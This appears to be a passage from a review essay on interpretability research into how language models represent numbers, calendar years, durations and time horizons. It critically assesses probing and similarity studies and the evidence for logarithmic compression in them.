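Kantamneni and Tegmark's straight line counts against the logarithmic account. In GPT-J, the leading principal component rose almost evenly from 0 to 99, whereas a logarithmic scale would put 10 halfway between 1 and 100. There was also a sharp break at 100. Cacioli found logarithmic distances, and the choice of numbers may explain part of the disagreement. Kantamneni and Tegmark used every number from 0 to 99, so 90 of their 100 points had two digits, and those points largely determined the leading direction. Cacioli used a list weighted towards small numbers. The models and layers also differed.

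Probes that assume a wave code also give the most exact readings. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained four probes on the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, taken before the first layer. There was one probe each for a linear code, a logarithmic code, binary digits and a set of waves. The wave probe recovered unseen numbers almost perfectly in most of the models and beat the linear and logarithmic probes. However, the researchers counted a reading as right only if it rounded to the exact number. Near 900, that requires a precision of about 0.06 per cent, so the linear and logarithmic probes could have tracked size well and still failed.

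Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the result to later layers and to numbers in ordinary text about medicine, cooking and other subjects. Accuracy on unseen numbers was above 90 per cent in most cases, and a probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others. For long numbers split into several tokens, the activation at the last token also encoded the earlier ones. A probe recovered the token just before it 99 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero five tokens back.

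At least one model, OLMo 2 32B, is an exception to this code. Kadlčík and colleagues found little sign of waves in its embeddings, and the wave probe did badly on it, yet the model got only 0.05 per cent of its additions wrong. The follow-up by Štefánik and colleagues left out models above 30 billion parameters, including this one, so their description of the code as almost perfectly universal covers only smaller models.

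Remainders also aren't always readable from a repeating pattern. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They then trained several networks on the same text and tried to read last digits from the embeddings. A transformer, the design behind most current models, scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older design, scored at chance even though its period-10 peak was larger.

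They prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to work. In a simplified version of their construction, each number below 100 is placed at the sum of its two digits, so 8, 17 and 26 all land at 8. The average position still rises with the last digit, which produces the peak, but no probe can tell the last digits of these three numbers apart. Successful probes are therefore better evidence than peaks. Fu and colleagues used probes to read remainders almost perfectly in models of up to 671 billion parameters.

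### The number 347 under each code

The table shows what a model would hold for 347 under each code.

| Code | What it holds for 347 | What is easy | What is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | A position 347 steps from zero | Differences and sums | The exact value, once noise exceeds one step |
| Logarithmic | log₂ 347 = 8.439 | Rough size, ratios, products | The last digit, sums |
| One circle per digit | Angles of 108°, 144° and 252° for 3, 4 and 7 | Each exact digit | Rough size, carrying |
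| Waves of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 | Angles of 180°, 144°, 252° and 169.2° | Remainders, sums | Rough size |

On a base-2 logarithmic scale, 348 is at 8.443, only 0.004 above 347, and an error of 2.3 per cent could turn 347 into anything from 339 to 355. Doubling a number is easy because it always adds 1 to the logarithm, but addition is harder because no simple operation on the logarithms of 347 and 125 gives the logarithm of their sum, 472.

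Adding two numbers on a wave means adding their angles. On the period-10 wave, 347 is at 252 degrees and 125 is at 180. They add up to 432 degrees, or 72 degrees past a full turn, which stands for a last digit of 2. On the period-100 wave, 347 is at 169.2 degrees and 125 is at 90. They add up to 259.2 degrees, which stands for 72. This gives the correct last two digits without carrying from units to tens. But 47, 347 and 447 have identical angles on all four waves, so the hundreds digit has to come from something other than these waves.

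Digit circles preserve the hundreds digit but represent size badly. Because 9 is next to 0, the hundreds circle places 947 as close to 47 as it places 347 to 447. But digit circles resist noise better than a scale of size does. Levy and Geva point out that an error of 1 per cent on a scale of size can turn 120 into 121. An error of the same proportion in a digit's angle still leaves it nearest to the right digit.

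The digit and wave codes overlap more than the separate papers suggest. The units circle and the period-10 wave are the same. On the period-100 wave, the numbers from 40 to 49 occupy one stretch of the circle and those from 50 to 59 the next, so a probe for the tens digit could succeed by reading that wave. Comparing numbers with the same tens digit would distinguish a tens circle from the period-100 wave, because 340 and 349 share one angle on the tens circle but are about 32 degrees apart on the wave.

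### How a linear probe can succeed on a compressed scale

Zhu and colleagues trained their linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number, so the probes' success is what we would expect from a logarithmic code. Cacioli describes the probes as fitting a linear target better than a logarithmic one, but Zhu and colleagues used only the logarithmic target. Cacioli also argues that the probes could work on a compressed scale because a logarithm is nearly straight over short stretches, but the numbers ran from two digits to ten, a range too wide for that to hold.

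A linear probe trained on x itself could succeed on a compressed scale too. Suppose a model's activations have two entries. The first is the base-10 logarithm, which is 0, 1 and 2 for the numbers 1, 10 and 100. The second is tiny: 0, 0 and 0.1. Distances depend almost entirely on the first entry, so the three numbers look logarithmically spaced. But the formula

1 + 9 × (first entry) + 810 × (second entry)

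gives exactly 1, 10 and 100. The probe straightens the curve by putting a large weight on a small departure from it. The price is sensitivity to noise, since an error of 0.01 in the second entry shifts the reading by 8. With thousands of entries a probe has many such departures to exploit.

The same mechanism helps explain why AlQuabeh and colleagues found less compression with partial least squares than with PCA. Their scaling index (1 for logarithmic, 10 for linear) rose in all six models when they switched to partial least squares. It was then between 1.15 and 2.62 in four models, 4.65 in Pythia-2.8B and 14.87 in Mistral-7B, though the Mistral figure had a standard deviation of 8.28.

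They attribute the change to using the raw number as the target, and the method's arithmetic shows how strongly that target affects the result. Partial least squares weights each activation by how far its number lies from the average, then adds the results to get its first direction. For bands around 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the average is about 2,800. The three lower bands are between 1,800 and 2,800 below it, and the top band is 7,200 above. The first direction therefore mainly reflects whatever separates the largest numbers from the rest. The last step, from 1,000 to 10,000, is bound to look wide along that direction, which raises the index.

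So the higher index is weak evidence that the models space numbers more linearly than PCA suggests. The two methods also picked different layers in every model, which could explain some of the difference. A fairer test would keep the layer fixed and run partial least squares twice, once with x as the target and once with log x. If the spacing came out linear for x and logarithmic for log x, the method would reveal little about the model's own scale.

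### Can a coarse magnitude coexist with exact codes?

A model may hold a coarse, compressed magnitude alongside exact digits and remainders, which would reconcile these findings. For example, the last two digits of 347 narrow the candidates to 47, 147, 247 and so on, and a rough size within 14 per cent is enough to choose the right one. GPT-2 XL appears to add in roughly this way, since Zhou and colleagues found that it combines an approximate answer with exact remainders. Researchers have also found both kinds of code in versions of Llama-3-8B. Cacioli found logarithmic distances, and Levy and Geva found digit circles.

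Cacioli's good logarithmic fit is not evidence against waves. Of the 26 numbers in that study, 16 are multiples of ten, and any wave of period 2, 5 or 10 has the same value at every multiple of ten. Such waves, however strong, could not affect the distances among those 16 numbers.

The evidence for a separate magnitude is weaker than it looks, because length and leading digits already determine rough size. A probe for log₂ x might succeed by combining digit codes, and the 2.3 per cent error is in the range that one or two leading digits would allow. Several results would count against the reconciliation:

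- **Steps at round numbers.** If the magnitude reading barely changed from 300 to 399 and then jumped at 400, it would be a by-product of the digits. A real scale of size would rise smoothly.
- **No magnitude left after removing the digits.** A researcher could delete the digit and wave directions from the activations and train a new magnitude probe on what remains. If that probe failed even on rough size, the model would have no separate code for it.
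- **Codes in different places.** Kadlčík and colleagues studied embeddings, Kantamneni and Tegmark mostly GPT-J, and Cacioli the upper layers of other models. If no single layer held both a magnitude and an exact code for the same numbers, the model would be converting one into the other at some point, not keeping them side by side.
- **A straight line under the waves.** The helix formula contains a. Replacing it with log a, and comparing the two fits over several powers of ten, would show whether the smooth part is compressed at all.

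The last test matters most for the question of logarithmic scales. There is fairly good evidence that models represent both a number's rough size and its exact digits. The evidence that rough size is represented logarithmically still comes mainly from distances between a few selected numbers, and the best fit to an evenly sampled range, GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99, is close to a straight line.

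## How models place calendar years

The thousand years that Li and colleagues tested, 1525 to 2524, are almost evenly spaced on an ordinary logarithmic scale, where the first decade is only 1.65 times as wide as the last. Strong compression can appear only if the scale measures distance from a point closer than year 0, and the obvious choice is the present. Measured from 2025, the years 2015 and 2005 are 10 and 20 years away, while 1535 and 1525 are 490 and 500 years away. On a logarithmic scale of those distances, the decade from 2005 to 2015 is 34 times as wide as the decade from 1525 to 1535.

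### Similarity ratings from twelve models

Li and colleagues applied Marjieh and colleagues' rating method to years, giving each of 12 models a million pairs to rate. They subtracted each rating from 1 to get a distance, and checked how well three formulas predicted it:

- plain logarithmic distance: |log i − log j|
- edit distance: the number of digits to change to turn one year into the other
- reference distance: |log|R − i| − log|R − j|| when both years are on the same side of the reference year R, and log|R − i| + log|R − j| when they are on opposite sides, with R set to 2025

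The control task was the same but used the word "number" in place of "year". The table shows the percentage of the variation in ratings that each formula explained. It leaves out the two smallest Llama models, whose year ratings none of the formulas predicted at all.

| Model | Years: plain log | Years: edit | Years: reference | Numbers: plain log | Numbers: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 | 42 | 58 | 76 | 59 |
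| Llama-3.1-70B | 49 | 44 | 58 | 71 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23 | 16 | 22 | 50 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 54 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 44 | 42 | 79 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54 | 47 | 63 | 79 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40 | 43 | 43 | 62 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28 | 30 | 31 | 54 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48 | 37 | 45 | 71 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 40 | 54 | 63 | 65 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models compress time logarithmically on either side of a reference point near 2025. The reference distance fit years best in six of the twelve models, by up to 9 percentage points over the plain logarithm. The link with model size is weaker than they suggest, since the fit for Qwen2.5-72B is half as good as for Qwen2.5-14B.

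The control gives the clearest evidence that the word "year" matters. In all ten models in the table, the reference distance did better relative to the plain logarithm for years than for numbers, although the digits were the same. But in seven of the ten, the reference distance explained more of the variation in number ratings than in year ratings, and for GPT-4o it was the best predictor of both. A model has no obvious reason to judge the plain number 1874 by its distance from 2025, so a good fit for the reference distance doesn't by itself show that a model has a sense of the present.

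### What the reference distance measures

The formula behaves oddly near the reference year. It is undefined for 2025. It puts 2024 and 2026 at a distance of zero, closer together than 2023 and 2024. It also puts 2015 further from 2035 than from 1525. Adding a constant, such as 1, to each gap is the usual fix, and it would solve the first two problems but not the third.

These cases involve few of the million pairs, but a more serious problem affects all of them. On a logarithmic scale that runs in both directions from 2025, most of the preceding 500 years crowd together at one end and most of the following 500 at the other. In natural logarithms, the average distance is about 1 for two years on the same side of 2025 and over 10 for two years on opposite sides. Whether the years are on the same side accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in the reference distance. A model that only sorted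 years into "past" and "future" would therefore score 94 per cent on the reference distance but only about 50 per cent on the plain logarithm. Li and colleagues interpret a smaller gap between the two scores, in the same direction, as logarithmic compression.

If a model spaced years evenly, so that its ratings followed the plain difference between two years, the reference distance would still explain about 69 per cent of the variation, more than it explained for any real model. The plain logarithm would explain 99 per cent, so no model rated years in exactly that way either. This probably explains the good fits in the number control.

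Li and colleagues fixed the reference at 2025 because they expected a fitted value to mix the effects of time, number and meaning. Fitting it would not have settled much, because 2025 is also the midpoint of the range they tested. A boundary in the middle of a range matches evenly spaced years better than a boundary anywhere else, so the best-fitting reference year might fall near 2025 even for a model with no notion of the present. Testing years from 1700 to 2100, for example, would have separated the present from the midpoint. Fitting the formula only to pairs of past years would also help, because a past-future boundary can't contribute to that fit.

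Li and colleagues also looked for the reference year without using the formula, by sliding a five-year window along the range to find where neighbouring years got the lowest similarity ratings. A fairly clear low point appeared in five models: 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. This is better evidence of compression than the fits, because it shows directly that these models distinguish recent neighbouring years more sharply than remote ones. But it covers only five of the twelve models, and Li and colleagues grant that other influences affect the exact years. Spelling may be one of them, since two digits change at once between 2009 and 2010 and between 2019 and 2020.

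The models also rated pairs of future years as more alike than pairs of past years, which doesn't fit a logarithmic scale around the present, because such a scale should be symmetrical. Li and colleagues suggest that texts contain little information about particular future years. If nothing in a model's training text distinguishes 2310 from 2320, the model will rate them as similar whatever scale it uses. The same explanation could partly apply to the sixteenth century.

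### Which year a model takes as the present

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used two methods to measure which year a model encodes as the current one. First, they prompted it with "In 1960 there", varied the year, and recorded the year at which "is", "are" and "will" became more likely than "was" and "were". For 13 base models, this switch came within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average, and in Llama-3.1-8B it came at 2022. Second, they asked for the current year. Two base versions of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gave scattered answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016. After instruction training, both consistently answered 2023.

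Stating a different year in the prompt changed the model's answer in 94.6 per cent of cases but moved the switch in verb tense in only 1.7 per cent. A model may therefore have no single present for a scale of time to start from, and Li and colleagues' ratings could depend on either of these measures or on neither. The reference years they found in three models, 2010 to 2012, are well before the models' training data is likely to have ended. They are closer to the years that appear most often in OLMo 2's training text, 2008 and 2010, though that is a different model. Perhaps the ratings distinguish most finely between years around those that texts discuss most, rather than around the year the model treats as the present.

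Van Adrichem and colleagues also found a single direction in OLMo2-7B's activations that distinguishes past from future. When they replaced a year's value along that direction with another year's, the tense of the next verb changed to match. Models can evidently represent the kind of past-future boundary that would inflate the fit of the reference distance. This makes it more urgent to test whether any graded structure remains after accounting for the boundary.

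### Neurons and probes

Li and colleagues also looked inside the ten open models. They gave each model the same four digits after the word "Year" and after the word "Number", and recorded the activity of the individual units, or neurons, in every layer. They kept the neurons that responded much more strongly to "Year" for over 95 per cent of the thousand values. These typically made up 0.67 to 1.71 per cent of all neurons and were mostly in the middle and later layers.

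In several models, the average activity of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest at a particular year and rose for earlier and later years. The pattern was clearest in the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The selection rule does not favour a low point near the present, so finding one there is evidence that these neurons respond differently to the present than to other years.

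The evidence that the rise is logarithmic is much weaker. Li and colleagues fitted activity to the logarithm of the distance from 2025, separately for past and future years, and reported the best layer for each model. The best fit, for past years in layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B, explained 0.756 of the variation. But a logarithm would explain slightly more, 0.77, even if activity rose in a straight line from 2024 back to 1525, and they give no straight-line fit for comparison. The neurons may well follow a compressed curve, but this result isn't enough to establish that.

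Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on each layer to predict the three distances while the model was rating a pair. In the smaller Llama models, the probes predicted the plain logarithmic distance best. In the larger ones, they predicted the reference distance about as well by the final layers. In the Qwen models, predictions of the plain distance improved first, then got much worse while predictions of the reference distance improved and peaked late. Li and colleagues see this as a progression from number to time, which is plausible, but the probes were reading the last token before the model gave its rating. The rating must already be present there by the late layers, so a probe will also be able to predict a distance that predicts the ratings. A probe for the reference distance could also score well by detecting whether the two years were on opposite sides of 2025.

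### Years along a curve

A small study of GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, provides cleaner evidence of compression. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into distinct features, to isolate the part that represents the years 1900 to 1999. All of these years were in the past for the model, so no past-future boundary can interfere. The hundred years formed a curve that bends through several dimensions, and they were in almost perfect order along it (rank correlation above 0.99).

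To measure distance along the curve, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and added up the links between one year and another. Later years were further apart than earlier ones, so even spacing did not fit. They tried the scale log(2019 − year), on which the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as wide as the decade from 1900 to 1910. Its correlation with distance along the curve was 0.99. Evenly spaced years would have produced a correlation of about 0.93, so the improvement is smaller than it may sound, but it agrees with the uneven spacing in the data.

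Modell and colleagues took 2019 from the model's release date rather than fitting it. They report only this one compressed scale, so a square root or a different starting year might fit equally well. Still, their result is more direct evidence than anything in the rating data, because it concerns the spacing of activations.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, reach a different description of a similar curve. They studied the years 1700 to 2020 in word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers learned from the words that appear near each other, here in Wikipedia. How often two years appear together, compared with chance, depended mainly on the interval between them, and fell off roughly exponentially as the interval grew. If that holds exactly, the squared distance between two years is proportional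 to

1 − exp(−Δ/σ)

where Δ is the interval and σ a constant. Distance then grows quickly over short intervals and levels off over long ones, but 1710 is as far from 1720 as 2000 is from 2010. There is no reference year. Karkada and colleagues found that the curve this predicts resembled both the word embeddings and the activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

Modell and colleagues found that the steps between neighbouring years widen towards the present in GPT-2 small, but the account based on intervals requires equal steps. Real data depart somewhat from the interval account, since the curve has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers heavily. Gemma also splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. No one seems to have measured both step widths and interval effects in the same large model.

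This work also shows how PCA can mislead. When the distance between the representations of two years depends only on the interval between those years, positions along the leading direction follow part of a sine wave, with the widest steps in the middle of the range and narrower ones towards both ends. A researcher who tested 1525 to 2524 and looked only at that direction would find the years around 2025 most widely spaced, even if every step along the full curve were equal.

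### Dates of people and events

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's Llama-2 models names instead of the year itself, and trained linear probes to recover the date. The names were of historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, and of songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. They also used *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes explained 84 per cent of the variation in death years, 89 per cent in release dates and 75 per cent in headline dates. They worked almost as well on centuries, decades or years left out of the probes' training. More flexible probes with a hidden layer of 256 neurons did no better, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as strong evidence that the models represent time linearly.

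To check whether the model uses this information, they looked for single neurons aligned with the probe's direction. Setting one of these neurons in Llama-2-7B to different fixed values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

Part of the probes' success may come from spelling. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same dates from short runs of letters in the names, without any language model. This explained 60 per cent of the variation for historical figures, 45 per cent for headlines and 16 per cent for songs, films and books. Names go in and out of fashion, which helps explain the result for historical figures. The 70-billion-parameter model explained 58 per cent of the remaining variation for historical figures, 54 per cent for headlines and 86 per cent for songs, films and books. This last group is therefore the best evidence that the model itself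 contributes knowledge of time.

These results are compatible with a compressed or curved scale. A linear probe can straighten a curve, as it can with numbers, and Karkada and colleagues prove a version of this for their wave-like curves, where each added wave makes the recovered year more exact. Something similar may be true of Gurnee and Tegmark's data. When they restricted the probes to a few principal components, the probes needed far fewer components to recover the order of the dates than to recover their values. They infer that the probe needs extra parameters to convert the model's coordinates into calendar time, which would be unnecessary if the model spaced dates evenly along its main directions.

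Their historical figures would make a good test of compression because they died between about 20 and 3,000 years before the model's release, a range wide enough to distinguish a linear scale from a logarithmic one. A researcher could test whether a few principal components better predict the year of death or the logarithm of the years since death.

AlQuabeh and colleagues looked for compression in how two Llama models represent years by asking them for the birth years of about a thousand celebrities. They kept only the correct answers and applied partial least squares to the activations at the question mark. In Llama-3.1-8B, the projected positions followed the order of the years fairly well (rank correlation 0.84), and the scaling index was 0.50, which they interpret as high compression. In Llama-3.2-1B, the rank correlation was 0.03, so its scaling index is not meaningful.

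The index of 0.50 doesn't support a logarithmic scale either. In their number experiment, the groups were powers of ten, so an index of 1 meant logarithmic spacing. For birth years, they divided the answers into four equally sized groups, from earliest to latest. If the groups covered equal spans of years, an index of 1 would mean a linear scale, and 0.50 would mean that each step is half as wide as the one before. Recent birth years would then be closer together than early ones, the reverse of what Li and colleagues and Modell and colleagues report. If the groups held equal numbers of people, the later groups probably covered fewer years, and the steps would shrink even on a linear scale.

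The spacing of years may matter for practical tasks. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 20 models on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events in five languages, and trained linear probes on the open models to recover the years 1990 to 2024. In languages with plenty of training text, how well the probe recovered the year was the strongest predictor of accuracy. In languages with little text, how badly the tokeniser broke up the dates mattered more. The probe results are weak evidence about spacing, because with only 35 years to fit, a linear probe could recover evenly spaced years even from a strongly compressed scale.

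## How models place durations and time horizons

Durations have a true zero, so six weeks is twice as long as three. Researchers can therefore test whether a model places durations on a logarithmic scale without first choosing a reference year. That choice caused much of the trouble with calendar years, whose numbers depend on where the calendar starts. Time horizons have the same advantage as durations because they are counted forward from now.

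The difficulty lies in the units. Of "90 minutes" and "2 hours", the shorter time has the larger number, so a model has to combine the number with the unit. On a logarithmic scale this takes a single addition:

log(3 weeks) = log 3 + log(1 week)

A model could come close to a logarithmic scale even if it represented only the order of the unit words. If second, minute, hour, day, week, month and year were equally spaced along a line, their positions would have a correlation of 0.98 with the logarithms of their lengths. A test with mixed units therefore has to rule out equal spacing.

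### Ten horizons from one day to 500 years

Gupta and Shenk took sentences about an awaited event and changed only the phrase for when it would happen. The ten phrases, such as "tomorrow" and "in a decade", placed the event a day, a week, a month or six months away, or 1, 5, 10, 50, 100 or 500 years away. They recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence in seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then averaged the activations for each phrase, which gave ten points per layer.

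They then measured how far each point lay along a direction learned from other sentences. At every layer, they trained probes to tell short horizons from long ones, using two sets of sentences. One set contained phrases such as "this afternoon" or "in five years", while the other had no time words and described activities that usually take under a week or over a year, such as covering utility costs or developing an estate plan. At their best layers, the probes were right about 99 per cent of the time.

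Positions along the probe's direction rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of days. The table shows how much of the variation in position the logarithm explained, averaged over layers. It also compares the logarithm with four other curves on the Akaike criterion. Positive scores favour the logarithm over the other curve, and Gupta and Shenk treat scores between −6 and 6 as inconclusive. The S-curve and the two-part line are both functions of log days.

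| Model | Explained by log (%) | Rank order | Power law | S-curve | Two-part line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | −9.4 | −12.7 |
| Gemma2-2B | 92.1 | 3.4 | 2.0 | −7.9 | −19.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.4 | 2.8 | 2.0 | −9.8 | −12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.6 | 3.7 | 2.0 | −10.6 | −14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.3 | 4.8 | 2.0 | −13.0 | −19.4 |
| Pythia-12B | 90.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −9.1 | −19.6 |
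| Qwen3-14B | 95.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | −8.8 | −10.7 |

Gupta and Shenk do not report a fit that is linear in days, but their results still show compression along this direction. If positions had been linear in days, the logarithm would have explained only 39 per cent of their variation, far less than it did in any model.

The fits don't show that the compression is logarithmic, because the logarithm would fit even better, at 99 per cent, if the phrases were placed at equal steps. Judging by the scores, rank order explained only about 1 to 3 percentage points less than the logarithm did. The logarithm fit better in 97 per cent of the 234 layers, but these fits are far from independent, because they all used the same ten phrases and each layer builds on the activations of the one before.

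### Flattening at the longest horizons

The S-curve and the two-part line fit decisively better than the logarithm in all seven models by Gupta and Shenk's own rule. Gupta and Shenk set both aside as refinements of the logarithmic law that capture a mild flattening at horizons of several centuries. That isn't a good reason to exclude them, because the criterion already penalises extra parameters, but the penalty is too small when there are only ten data points. The usual correction for small samples would shift the scores of these two curves by 11 points in the logarithm's favour. The comparison with the S-curve would then be inconclusive in every model, and the two-part line would fit decisively better in only three. Ten data points are probably too few to settle the shape of the curve.

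The flattening also weakens the case against rank order. Each of the first three steps in the list multiplies the horizon by 5.7 on average, and each of the last six by 3.2, so the logarithm rises a little more slowly towards the end of the list, while rank rises by the same amount at every step. Any curve that flattens there will tend to fit the logarithm better than rank order, whether or not the model represents ratios.

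The power law's score of 2.0 is exactly the penalty for its one extra parameter, so letting the exponent vary did not improve the fit. This is odd, because a slightly negative exponent should have captured some of the flattening. The fitting routine may not have allowed negative exponents, and the same may be true in Cacioli's number study.

Part of the flattening could come from the probe. Training a probe only to separate short from long doesn't require it to separate "in five years" from "in fifty years", since both count as long. Four of the ten test phrases were also in the training set with time phrases, always labeled "long". More than half of the long phrases in that set began with "in", but none of the short phrases did. The five longest test phrases also begin with "in", so a direction learned from that set may partly reflect wording. The set without time words would provide a cleaner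 direction, but Gupta and Shenk's description of the fits doesn't specify which probe they used.

Another problem is that a sentence can become stranger as its time horizon grows. In one, a family is waiting for a child to be born, which makes sense with "next month" but is absurd with "in five hundred years". If this happens in many of the sentences, the positions may partly reflect that strangeness.

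The existing data could test more directly whether the spacing is logarithmic or reflects only rank order. Three of the steps double the horizon (six months to a year, five years to a decade, and fifty years to a century), and three others multiply it by five (one year to five, ten to fifty, and a hundred to five hundred). On a logarithmic scale, the fivefold steps should be 2.3 times as wide as the doublings. If only the order matters, all six should be equally wide.

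### A winding path

These fits describe positions along a single direction. To examine the whole arrangement, Gupta and Shenk kept the first ten principal components and drew a smooth curve through the ten points in order of time horizon. They divided the curve's length by the straight-line distance between its ends.

The ratio would be 1 for a straight path and at least 9 for ten points with no order, each equally far from every other. In the first layer of the four Qwen models, it was between 7.3 and 8.0, which is close to no order. In the middle third of the layers, it averaged between 3.3 and 4.8 across the seven models. The main text describes a fall towards 1, but these figures don't support that.

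A ratio of 3 or 4 could mean that the path curls round on itself, that each phrase's particular wording displaces it sideways, or both. Plots of Qwen3-4B show a tangled path at layer 2, an orderly one at layer 16 and a loop at layer 34. Whatever the cause, most of the distance between neighbouring horizons is not progress along the line from short to long. A logarithmic fit along the probe's direction is therefore compatible with distances that are not logarithmic.

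Gupta and Shenk also correlated distances along the curve with distances between the horizons themselves. In Qwen3-4B, this correlation averaged only 0.18 for prompts with time phrases, although the logarithm explained 94 per cent of the variation along the probe's direction. In Gemma2-2B it averaged 0.81. These figures are hard to interpret because the definition doesn't specify whether distances between horizons are in days, log days or levels.

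### Nineteen durations from one second to one year

Cacioli's study of 26 numbers also included 19 durations from one second to one year, each expressed in a natural unit such as minutes or hours. Cacioli analysed the 171 distances between the durations in the same way as the distances between the numbers. A logarithmic scale fit the distances between durations better than a linear one in all 16 upper layers of both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The arrangement of the durations hardly depended on the sentence in which each one appeared.

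A linear scale is easy to beat over a range from one second to one year, because every duration up to a day falls within the first 0.3 per cent of the line. It therefore predicts almost no difference between five seconds and five hours, so it will fit poorly for any model that places seconds, minutes and hours apart from one another.

The power law was a closer competitor, with the best Akaike score in 9 of the 16 layers in Llama and 4 of the 16 in Mistral. The logarithm scored best in the rest. Cacioli suggests that models compress time slightly less than a logarithm would. Over so wide a range, even a small exponent makes a visible difference. An hour falls 47 per cent of the way from a second to a year on a logarithmic scale, but only 27 per cent of the way with an exponent of 0.1. Still, the 171 distances are not independent, so a small difference in score is weak evidence for either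 curve.

A more serious problem is that when an expression had several tokens, Cacioli recorded the activation at the last one, which in "5 minutes" is normally the unit word. Two durations in minutes, unlike one in minutes and one in hours, were therefore measured at the same word. This alone would tend to put durations with the same unit close together.

Durations with the same unit are also close together on a logarithmic scale. The unit word alone accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the durations in a similar list: 1, 10 and 30 seconds; 1, 10 and 30 minutes; 1, 6 and 12 hours; 1 and 3 days; 1 and 2 weeks; 1, 3 and 6 months; and 1 year. A model that arranged the unit words in order and ignored the numbers would therefore look strongly logarithmic. Cacioli separated the effect of size from that of digit count for numbers, but the study did not separate the effect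 of length from that of the unit word for durations.

### Whether "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" coincide

Cacioli found that a duration's representation changes with its unit. Activations for equal durations in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less similar than activations for different durations in the same unit. Cacioli calls the geometry "form-specific", meaning that it depends on how the text expresses a duration.

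The registered plan was to check whether the models represented equal durations in different units similarly and, if the representations were too dissimilar, to repeat the analysis with every duration in seconds. They were too dissimilar, but Cacioli did not repeat the analysis, partly because both models compared durations at chance level anyway. Cacioli also argues that the geometry results are unaffected because they don't depend on how the models make comparisons. But the distances between activations are the evidence for a compressed scale of time, and the check shows that those distances depend heavily on the unit.

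It is therefore doubtful that Cacioli measured a scale of duration. On such a scale, "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" would have the same position. Cacioli measured distances between full activations, which combine duration with wording and everything else the activations hold. The two phrases may still have the same position along some direction that this method did not isolate. The unit check shows that the distances can't establish a common scale inside the model, but it doesn't rule one out.

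The planned rerun would not have settled this either. With every duration in seconds, the test items would run from "1 second" to "31,536,000 seconds", and the result could simply reflect how the model spaces numbers. Two other designs would be more informative:

- **An unseen unit.** A researcher could train a probe to predict duration from phrases in seconds, minutes and days, then test it on phrases in hours. Success would require a position for duration that the different units share.
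- **Equal ratios with and without a change of unit.** On a logarithmic scale of duration, going from "1 minute" to "1 hour" should cover the same distance along the relevant direction as going from "1 minute" to "60 minutes".

Another way to rule out the influence of unit words is to study elapsed time that the text never states. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote documents that switched between English and German and between two topics at regular intervals. They used linear decoders to estimate how many sentences had passed since the last switch from the activation at the end of each sentence. In four models, with counts from 0 to 50, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true count. But a rank correlation doesn't measure spacing, so it doesn't show whether the models represent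 the step from 1 to 2 sentences as wider than the step from 40 to 41. Sentences are also only a rough stand-in for hours or years.

### From a range of horizons to a two-way choice

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied time horizons in a setting where they affect a decision. They define a time horizon as the future moment at which someone judges the outcomes of a choice. Their prompts ask the head of a household to choose between two investments, for example $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts also state one of 16 horizons, from one second to five centuries, and the model has to pick the option that brings the greatest benefit within that horizon.

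The researchers ran PCA on the activations for 4,588 such prompts, at 15 layers and 16 prompt positions, in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model that answers without reasoning first. The activations formed clusters ordered from seconds to centuries, along what looks like a curved path. This order appeared at several positions well after the words that state the horizon, including the ends of later sections of the prompt. The model therefore carries information about the horizon forward, which Cacioli's measurements at the unit word could not show.

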